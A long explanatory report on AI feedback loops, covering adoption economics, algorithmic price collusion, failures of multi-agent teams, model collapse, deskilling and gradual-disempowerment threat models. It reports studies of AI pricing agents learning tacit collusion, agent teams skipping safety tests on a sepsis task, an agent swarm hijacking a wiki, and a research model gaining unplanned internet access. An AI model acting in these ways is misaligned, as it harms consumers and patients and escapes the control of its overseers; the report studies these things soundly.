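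Competitive pressure to adopt AI seems weaker elsewhere. The share of respondents who reported using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year at large organisations, but stayed at 22% at smaller ones. Colajanni also found small and medium-sized businesses lagging in every European country in the study. If competition were forcing every organisation to adopt AI, smaller ones should be catching up, unless they mostly compete with one another or can't afford the technology.

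Competition can also increase the use of AI without making anyone better off. Narayanan and Kapoor cite law and scientific research, where productivity gains can feed an arms race. If AI helps both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, neither side gains an advantage and the court has twice as much to read.

Use also produces data and experience that developers can turn into better products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. This makes the feedback loop reinforcing but slow, because products can't improve faster than people adopt them. Self-driving cars took decades for this reason. But *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) suggests that AI companies could take a shortcut by paying people to record themselves doing a job and training models on the recordings.

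### Could layoffs lead to more automation?

Some economists worry about a more destructive loop, in which companies replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by automating further. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why companies might cut too many jobs even if they all saw the danger.

Suppose that replacing a worker saves a company $30,000 a year, but the worker's lost spending costs all companies together $40,000. If ten equal companies share that loss, the one that automates loses $4,000 of sales and comes out $26,000 ahead. The ten together are $10,000 worse off, but each has the same incentive to automate. With two companies, each would bear $20,000 of the loss, and automating would still be profitable. A single company would bear the whole loss, so it would keep the worker. More competition therefore makes the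 problem worse, and so does cheaper or better AI, because it increases the saving.

In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap*, universal basic income, retraining, profit-sharing and taxes on capital income can't solve the problem. The only solution is a tax on automation equal to the loss that each company imposes on the others. In the example with ten companies, the tax would be $36,000 per worker, more than the $26,000 the company would gain. The paper adds that the revenue could fund retraining, which would help people replace their lost income and so reduce the tax needed later.

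Economists usually object that the money companies save becomes higher profits, higher wages or lower prices, and that people spend some of it on other things, which creates jobs. Yotzov and colleagues acknowledge that their employment forecasts leave this effect out. Central banks can also cut interest rates to support spending, though this stops working if rates are already near zero. The model applies best where displaced workers stay poor and the people who gain save most of their gains.

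So far the effect is too small to test. The executives in the first survey expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years. If wages make up 60% of income and the people who lose their jobs halve their spending, total spending would fall by about 0.2%. The same executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8%.

The last step of the loop is also uncertain. A company with falling sales has a reason to cut costs by automating, but it also has less money to invest and less work to automate. And companies can choose what kind of AI to use. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that the technology does not force developers to try to replace workers instead of helping them.

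### Electricity, public opposition and the law

Cunningham and colleagues name electricity, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on computing power. In the short run, shortages of chips or electricity create damping feedback, because demand from AI raises prices and discourages some buyers. Over several years, high prices encourage suppliers to build more factories and power stations, so a shortage may delay AI without limiting it permanently.

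Ireland shows how the growth of data centres can slow itself down. Their share of the country's electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to about a fifth in 2023. The grid operator, worried about supply, largely stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin for several years.

Public opposition to data centres could have a similar effect. As companies build more of them, more people live near one or blame them for higher electricity bills, and councils face more pressure to refuse permission. But a developer that is refused in one place may build in another. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue, and the developer kept pursuing it outside the city. Opposition slows AI as a whole only if it is common enough to leave companies with few good sites, or if it leads to national rules.

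Regulation and liability can be friction or feedback. An existing rule that bars software from giving legal advice is friction. A new rule that follows a series of accidents with AI agents is damping feedback, since wider use of agents caused the accidents. Clear rules can also speed up adoption. For example, a hospital may not buy an AI system until it knows who will pay when the system makes a mistake.

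Damping feedback also occurs inside companies. The more text and code AI produces, the more staff have to check. If checking takes longer than doing the task by hand, people will stop using AI for it.

### "AI as normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor combine many of these obstacles into a general argument that AI will transform the economy, but over decades. They call AI a "normal" technology, but they also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean minor. Their original essay separates invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use them) and adoption. Narayanan (2026), *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to AI researchers, describes four stages, the last of which is adaptation, when organisations, laws and habits change. Adaptation has barely begun.

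Each stage has its own speed limit. A laboratory can release a better model every few months, but hospitals and courts can't reorganise themselves that often. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising. On this view, faster invention doesn't speed up adaptation much, because better AI design can't remove obstacles that lie outside the AI system. This view also implies that today's models would go on changing the economy for a couple of decades even if AI stopped improving now.

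Narayanan supports this with measurements of reliability. Two AI agents can both score 70% on a benchmark but differ in how useful they are. If one always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. If the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task, it will get through ten runs of the same job without a failure only about 3% of the time. Narayanan's team found that accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

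Software development is Narayanan's main case study, because programmers adopted AI early. Writing and debugging code was about a third of the job. The other two parts were deciding what to build, and testing, delivering and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding instant and changed nothing else, a team could do at most 1.5 times as much work. Narayanan thinks the other two parts are arguably growing, which would be damping feedback.

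Making work cheaper can also increase demand for it. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reports that the Mayo Clinic has since begun using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists.

The newest version of the argument puts more weight on reform. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI spreads. But they criticise people who point to an obstacle, such as the years that clinical trials take, without looking for ways to reduce it. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and they think it is a mistake to resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If such reforms succeed, adaptation could be faster than it was for earlier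 technologies.

### Could AI do the reorganising itself?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of the argument about speed, and says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. It objects that the slowness of institutions is evidence about institutions rather than the technology, so a slow start doesn't show that the eventual change will be ordinary. That objection is fair, but it concerns the size of the change rather than its speed.

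A more direct challenge is that AI may remove the obstacles itself. Electric motors could not redesign a factory, so owners had to wait for engineers and managers to work out how. AI can already write the software that connects it to a company's systems, and theahura sees no reason why it could not also manage other AIs. Each improvement in AI would then make reorganisation easier, and the main thing slowing adoption would become part of a reinforcing loop.

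There is some evidence from software that the spread of AI speeds itself up, as companies are building their own programs instead of buying them. But most evidence from other kinds of work points the other way. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports executives saying that most companies have given workers AI tools and don't yet know what to do next. AI could suggest an answer, but someone would still have to persuade the staff, move the budget and accept the blame if it failed. A clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years will take five years however good the AI is.

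New companies could avoid many of these problems by building around AI from the start, as Japanese weaving firms did with electric looms. The economy could then change even if established firms didn't reorganise, because they would lose their customers to the new ones. Yotzov and colleagues' survey would miss some of this, since it leaves out firms that don't exist yet. They note that Americans have been starting more businesses since 2021, and even more since early 2025, but the increase began before ChatGPT and may have little to do with AI.

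Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events. Professional forecasters and bots nearly tied in summer 2026, which doesn't refute the prediction, but the gap was much larger a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor's wider claim about adaptation is harder to test, because decades of slow change would at first look the same as a few slow years followed by a rapid one.

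### Which loops have researchers measured?

Researchers have measured parts of most of these loops, but a reproduction number requires following an effect all the way round.

| Loop | What the data show | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and investment | Rapid growth in spending | How much later investment each dollar brings in |
| Competition | Adoption by size of company | How many rivals adopt AI because one company did |
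| Data and experience | More hours of use | How much that use improves later products |
| Lost demand | Little effect on total employment | Whether weaker sales lead to more automation |
| Checking AI's work | Workers' reports of extra review time | Whether review grows as fast as AI's output |
| Electricity and opposition | Limits in particular places | Whether they slow AI overall or move it elsewhere |

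Competition may be the easiest to measure. When a software supplier adds AI to a program, the companies already using it get AI for reasons unrelated to their rivals. If those rivals then adopt AI sooner than similar companies elsewhere, the difference measures the competitive pressure. Suppose ten companies get AI this way, which leads to three extra adoptions among their rivals, and those three lead to about one more. Then R is about 0.3, and competition adds less than half to the original number of adopters.

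## Do interacting AI systems produce behaviour and failures that no one designed?

Interacting AI systems produce behaviour that no one designed. In experiments, pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without being told to, and teams of AI agents have built more dangerous software than one agent working alone. There is less evidence about cascades. The best-documented cascade among automated systems happened in 2010, and the programs involved followed simple rules.

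### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Companies can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut would start a price war. Economists call this tacit collusion. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn it by trial and error.

Two programs repeatedly set prices at the same moment, each choosing from 15 options. A program remembered only the last pair of prices, so it could face 15 × 15 = 225 situations. It kept a score for each price in each situation, and updated the score whenever it used that price:

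new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best score in the next situation)

The programs chose prices at random at first, then gradually shifted to the price with the highest score. Because the formula counts the next situation as well as today's profit, a program could learn that a price cut that raises profit today lowers it later.

The programs' profits ended up 85% of the way from the level expected under ordinary competition to the level expected under monopoly. To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other typically responded by cutting its own price, most often by about 13%, and both prices then climbed back over five to seven periods. The original cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3–4%. This damping feedback kept prices high, though nobody had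 written the matching price cuts into the programs. Programs with no memory, which could not respond to an earlier price cut, set almost competitive prices.

The programs learned slowly, taking 850,000 periods to settle in one typical setting. That is 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

There is also some evidence from real markets. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations had adopted it from abrupt changes in how they set prices, because they had no record of who had bought it. They found that adoption raised profit margins only at stations with local competitors, and that where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. Tacit collusion would have this effect, but companies rarely disclose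 how their software works, so we don't know whether the software had learned to punish price cuts.

Language models need no such training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents based on GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 periods and told each to maximise its long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions, profits were close to monopoly levels. Prices were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The researchers also rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices than before, so concern about price wars probably contributed to the high prices. GPT-5.2, a much newer model, gave similar results.

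*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that high prices depend on which agents are competing. The "patient" agents in its experiments had instructions to maximise profit over a long period.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
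| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |

Prices also depend on how a company uses a model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), agents kept prices high when they saw every past price and set a new one each period. When they saw only summaries and updated their pricing plans less often, competition pushed prices down. Regulators therefore can't predict prices from the model and its instructions alone. They may also lack a legal remedy, because competition law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes.

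People also collude tacitly, but perhaps less readily in larger groups. With four sellers, Calvano and colleagues' programs still achieved 56% of the possible extra profit. In early laboratory experiments, people almost never colluded in groups that size, though in some later experiments people could do about as well as the programs.

### Conventions among language models

Language models can also form conventions, as people did in Centola's experiment. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of 24 to 200 agents play a similar game, in which randomly paired agents scored points for choosing the same name. Agents could see only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them that they belonged to a population. Each population still settled on one name.

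Some names won more often than others, even when individual agents with no history showed no preference between them. Suppose that after a mismatch, agents switch from name Q to name M slightly more often than from M to Q. Testing one new agent would reveal no bias. But M would become slightly more common each round, which would give other agents more reason to choose it. A developer who checks a model for bias one conversation at a time could miss this kind of bias.

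Committed minorities could overturn a convention, but how large they had to be varied widely between models. As with Centola's results, this finding may not carry over to conventions that people care about.

### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether a model that behaves safely alone also does so in a team. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest cost $500 each, which brought the average to at least $1,445. So the agents had to choose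 between safety and cost.

A study of five Claude models compared a single agent doing a whole job with a team in which a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs detected a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model performs alone, or in a team on a different task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will perform.

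On the sepsis task, the main cause seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, as when each bystander at an emergency leaves it to someone else to help. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on patient records, and less likely to try to fix a danger when they found one. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these differences in behaviour, 84% of the gap disappeared. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

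Having the agents chat as a group and review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The agents in that study all worked towards the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead gave each agent its own user and had the users compete for something limited. It tested five models in 77 scenarios across four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, group orders and bookings, and a queue for software changes. In all four, the group of agents generally did worse than a single agent serving everyone.

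In the computing-budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. Many team members did nothing. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding an agent to lead the others improved the results.

A leader did not help with group orders, where the problem was that agents often placed an order before reading a message another agent had already sent. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams without changes, about 45% succeeded. When they also blocked agents from ordering while messages were unread, 73% succeeded. At the clinic, instructions that included always booking urgent patients for the same day raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

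These failures are emergent because tests of individual agents would not have revealed them. But the researchers created the conflicts deliberately, and fairly ordinary changes to rules or responsibilities removed much of the problem. Neither study measured whether one agent's lapse caused further lapses, as would happen in a cascade.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US futures and securities regulators reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

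Prices were already falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, that tracked the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought many of them and soon tried to resell them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading increased the volume, which made the investment company's program sell faster. For example, at 9% of volume, the program would sell 4,500 contracts a minute if traders exchanged 50,000, and 9,000 if they passed the same contracts around twice as fast, even though no new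 buyers had appeared. Because of this reinforcing loop and a shortage of buyers, the contracts lost more than 5% of their value in under five minutes.

The fall spread to individual shares, partly through firms that traded in both markets. Many automated systems then paused because prices had moved so sharply, which left even fewer buyers. Some sell orders met only placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and a few shares in the consultancy Accenture sold for one cent each.

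At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and by about three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier prices. Researchers still disagree about how much the large sale mattered. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to charges that included manipulating the same futures market by placing orders he meant to cancel.

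The crash was a cascade with reinforcing feedback, but it was not a tipping point, because prices did not settle into a new state.

### Tight coupling and shared models

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to have serious accidents, however careful their operators are. These systems are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators cannot foresee or readily understand, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another with too little slack for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff usually have time to fix a mix-up in one department.

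Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. Perrow warned that extra safety devices can make such accidents more likely, because the devices themselves can fail or mislead operators.

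Critics reply that aircraft carriers and air traffic control have both properties but few serious accidents, thanks to training and constant checks. The theory also has no agreed measure of coupling, so it is easy to call a system tightly coupled after it has failed. AI agents could tighten coupling by replacing people who would have paused to ask a question, or loosen it by noticing faults sooner than people would.

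Services built on the same AI model can fail together even if nothing else connects them. Suppose each of 100 services fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, one service fails per day on average, and the chance that ten or more fail on a given day is less than one in a million. If all the services depend on one model and fail only when it does, the average is still one failure a day, but all 100 fail together three or four times a year. No service's failure causes another's, so this is not a cascade. Using several models reduces the danger, but Kolt and colleagues point out that an attack on one model may also work on others with a similar design.

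Agents that share a model can also get in one another's way. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. One server could handle six jobs per round and the other two. When agents running on an OpenAI model could see how many requests each server had received, they kept choosing the same server, and the group took longer to finish than it did without this information. All 16 chose the larger server, the ten it rejected all switched to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all went back to the larger one.

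In later tests, Ezaki and colleagues gave agents numbers but no instructions for using them. With two of the models, groups completed more jobs when each agent had a different number than when all had the same one, because the agents spread themselves across the servers.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence linking the outages, which together looked like a cascade, or showing that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI.

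Chance alone produces clusters more often than people expect. If major outages happen independently and average one a week, the probability of five or more in any given week is about 0.4%, but the probability of at least one such week in a year is about 17%.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. It has found many security flaws, and organisations are hurrying to fix them, which can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. If hurried repairs doubled the average from one outage a week to two, weeks with five or more would become about 14 times as common, even if no outage triggered another. To establish that this was a cascade, investigators would have to find that one failure led to the next, for example because the bank relied on a Microsoft service that was down.

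### Loops through data

AI systems can also affect one another, or their own successors, through the data they learn from. This can create a feedback loop when a prediction changes the outcome it is about, which is called performative prediction. Suppose a program overvalues each house in a street by $10,000, and buyers and sellers settle halfway between its estimate and the price they would otherwise have agreed. Each house then sells for $5,000 too much. If developers retrain the program on those sales, its next estimates will be $5,000 too high, and if the cycle repeats, the ones after that will be $2,500 too high.

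The reproduction number R is 0.5 here, so the error fades. If people followed the estimates completely, R would be 1 and the error would persist. The error would grow only if they overreacted, perhaps by taking a high estimate as a sign that prices would rise further. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved more generally in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles down if predictions affect outcomes weakly enough.

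This loop also makes errors harder to see. When the program's estimate is $10,000 too high, the sale prices make it look only $5,000 too high. If everyone followed its estimates, the program would seem perfectly accurate. Credit ratings had similar effects long before modern AI, because a lower rating can raise a company's borrowing costs and so make it more likely to default.

A second loop arises when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues did this over several generations and found that the models got worse and lost rare content first. To see why rare content goes first, suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of a model's output. A sample of 1,000 words has about a 37% chance of missing it. If it does, a new model trained only on that sample will never use the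 word, and neither will any model trained only on the new model's output. Real training sets are far larger, but they contain many facts and expressions that are much rarer.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers need not throw away their old data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. A simple statistical model explains the difference. If every generation replaces the data and adds one unit of error, there are ten units after ten generations. If the data accumulate, each new generation makes up a smaller share of the total, and the error is at most

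1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64 units.

Even in Shumailov and colleagues' experiments, keeping a tenth of the original data prevented most of the damage. AI-generated data can also be useful, and Kolt and colleagues note that such data were central to the development of DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason. But old data can't cover new events, so developers will need reliable new sources, and text written by AI is still hard to filter out.

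### From small experiments to whole economies

The experiments are good evidence that these mechanisms exist but weak evidence of how much they will affect an economy. Most involved between two and a few dozen agents. In a real market, customers can leave, new sellers can arrive, and a company can switch off an agent that is losing money. Any of these could provide damping feedback that the experiments left out. Keppo and colleagues say that companies began using language models to set prices too recently for researchers to study the effects at scale.

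Similarity between agents may matter more than how many there are. High prices were usually harder to sustain when sellers differed in their goals or information, and crowding eased when agents had different numbers. The experiments may therefore be a better guide if most companies use the same few models in the same way. But agents that use the same model can still differ, because companies can give them different data and instructions.

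For larger systems, researchers often rely on scenarios. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how trading agents in an electricity market might follow one another and make prices unstable. Such a scenario can help engineers decide what to test, but it does not show how likely the problem is.

Some failures have already happened outside the laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues mention a swarm of AI agents that hijacked a public wiki. But one such incident doesn't show that failures spread from one organisation to another. A long run of small incidents also wouldn't rule out a very large one, because cascade sizes can have heavy tails.

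The regulators who investigated the 2010 crash had detailed, time-stamped trading records and still took almost five months to publish their findings. To measure how often one AI agent's failure causes another's, researchers would need similar records from many companies, including records of failures that did not spread.

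## Could dependence on AI become too costly to reverse?

Dependence on AI could become too costly to reverse, but no study has shown that this has happened in any profession or country. The best evidence is about lost skills, and it is short-term and disputed. According to two well-known arguments, whole societies could pass a point of no return, but neither establishes where that point is.

Dependence on AI would show hysteresis if people kept using AI under conditions in which they would never have adopted it. Suppose a hospital pays staff $1 million a year to read scans, and replaces them when an AI system can do the work for less. If the system's price later rises to $1.2 million a year, the staff would again be less expensive. But recruiting and training them would cost $3 million, or $600,000 a year over five years, so the hospital keeps the AI until its price passes $1.6 million. The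 hysteresis is the gap between the $1 million below which the hospital adopts the AI and the $1.6 million above which it drops it.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies a similar idea to institutions. It describes a "reversibility threshold" past which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that no institution would choose to do it. The paper leaves the value of this threshold open.

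### Many moderate harms and one shock

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe involve a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes a different route, called the accumulative hypothesis:

1. AI causes many separate harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, none of which threatens civilisation by itself.
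2. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so harm in one can spread to the others and grow.
3. The harms accumulate, and societies become less able to recover from each new one.
4. Eventually a modest shock sets off a cascade.
5. The resulting collapse is permanent.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and financial markets, already destabilized by AI, crash. Years of faked media have left people distrustful, so unrest spreads and regional conflicts grow into wars. But an attack on three continents at once is not a modest shock, so the scenario does little to support the fourth step.

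The third step requires harms to outpace repairs. Suppose AI adds five points of damage a year and society repairs a tenth of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at 50 points, where repairs match new harm. If society instead repairs a quarter each year, the damage levels off at 20 points. Whether damage reaches a dangerous level therefore depends on how quickly society repairs it as well as how much AI adds.

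The last step is the weakest. Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is evidence that disruption can spread everywhere, but not that it lasts. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) take accumulating harms seriously but cite an argument that a collapse with no eventual recovery is extremely improbable.

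### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. A government that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. If AI did their jobs, the government could ignore them and still function.

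A general strike today would stop most production. If AI did 95% of the work, the same strike might stop only 5%, unless the remaining human tasks were essential. People would have less bargaining power and find it harder to win laws that protect their role, which would make it easier to replace more of them. Employers and governments would also have less reason to invest in human skills, so people would fall further behind AI. A country that kept people in charge might struggle to compete with countries that didn't.

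Oil-rich states provide a partial test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue and depend less on taxpayers. Many are autocratic, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive a fall in the state's need for taxes, though Norway still needs its people's work.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose every realistic way of taking the decisions back, such as legal authority over the system or a workable replacement for it.

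| | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Each harm weakens society's defences against the next | Lost influence makes further losses harder to prevent |
| Threshold | A modest shock becomes enough to cause collapse | People can no longer regain their influence |
| New state | Permanent global collapse | People survive, perhaps comfortably, without control |
| Unspecified | The threshold's value, and how fast societies repair harm | The threshold's value, and the strength of the loop |

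### How much skill do people lose?

The most discussed evidence from real workplaces comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after.

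AI may not have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had become less skilled. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues studied a centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called their results reassuring.

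Experiments on learners show more consistent losses. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted access to AI did better while practicing but, once they no longer had it, scored 17% lower on exams than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers eliminated the loss. *Brainrot* (2026) reports that in a study of 52 novice programmers, those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors.

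How people use AI seems to matter as much as how often. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for help with logic puzzles did worse after the help ended, particularly if they had done less of the thinking themselves. But weaker solvers may have asked for more help in the first place. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that reducing people's use of AI was not enough to improve their later performance without it.

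None of these studies tested for hysteresis, which would require following people after they went back to working without AI. *AI as Teammate* (2026) argues that when trained people lose a skill, assessments can detect the decline and renewed practice should in principle reverse it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) calls irreversible decline a modelling hypothesis.

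Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model in which skill loss does have a threshold. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work that people delegate to AI:

change in skill = α × (skill + 0.01) × (1 − skill) × (1 − D) − β × skill × D

In the model, people's skill changes through learning and forgetting. Learning requires practice and is slow for people with little skill, while forgetting speeds up as people delegate more. α sets the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. When AI is better than people, they delegate more and practise less, so their skill declines and AI's advantage grows. In simulations, average skill stayed above 0.80 when AI's ability was below 0.80, but settled at about 0.59 when AI's ability was 0.85 and 0.16 when it was 0.90.

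This model has hysteresis, meaning that undoing the change that caused a loss of skill may not reverse the loss. If people's skill has fallen to 0.1, replacing their AI with a weaker one rated 0.7 won't restore it, because the weaker AI is still much better than they are. Park and colleagues say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover. But by their own equation, if people stopped delegating altogether, those starting with no skill would take only about four times as long to reach half of full skill as those starting with a quarter of it. It would be harder to persuade people to practise while AI remained better than they were.

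Park and colleagues say the threshold is a hypothesis derived from their model, not an observed fact. By their measure, the leading models passed it in 2023, so skills should already have begun to fall sharply in occupations that rely heavily on AI. Group averages could hide this drop. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) explains that if each person's skill falls abruptly but at a different time, the average falls smoothly, so researchers need to track individuals.

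A profession can also lose a skill without anyone forgetting it. Suppose careers last 30 years, equal numbers of people retire each year, and no newcomers learn to work without AI. After ten years, a third of the profession lacks the skill, and after 30 years nobody has it. Practice alone might not restore the skill then, because no experienced colleagues would be left to teach it.

### Backups, investment and competitors

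More reliable AI can also make failures rarer but more damaging, because organisations may get rid of the systems they would need if the AI failed. Suppose a backup team costs $1 million a year and would prevent a $50 million loss whenever the AI broke down. The team is worth keeping if breakdowns happen more than once every 50 years. If better AI breaks down only once a century, the company saves money on average by closing the team, but each breakdown then costs it $50 million.

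Rules can preserve backups that companies would otherwise drop. The US aviation regulator recommends that pilots fly manually more often. In Park and colleagues' simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI almost doubled their skill, from 0.16 to 0.31. The adoption surveys provide little data on how many companies have closed their older systems, so there is no good measure of how many backups companies have dropped.

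Investment that depends on continued growth also makes a halt expensive. A data centre that costs $10 billion and lasts five years loses about $2 billion in value each year it stands idle, so its owners have a strong reason to oppose a halt. This is part of what Hughes called momentum. But a financial crash would not force anyone to keep using AI. The buildings and chips would remain, as the tracks did after the railway mania.

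An organisation that has kept its skills and backups can still fall behind competitors if it reverses its dependence on AI. If the time horizons of rival laboratories' models kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow by about 7% during an 11-day pause and tenfold during a year-long one. An agreement to stop together would remove most of this disadvantage, but lost skills would still take years to rebuild.

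### What do pauses and bans show?

OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause shows that a leading developer can stop, at least briefly, despite competition. But customers did not have to give up the models they were already using, so the pause did not test whether society can manage without AI.

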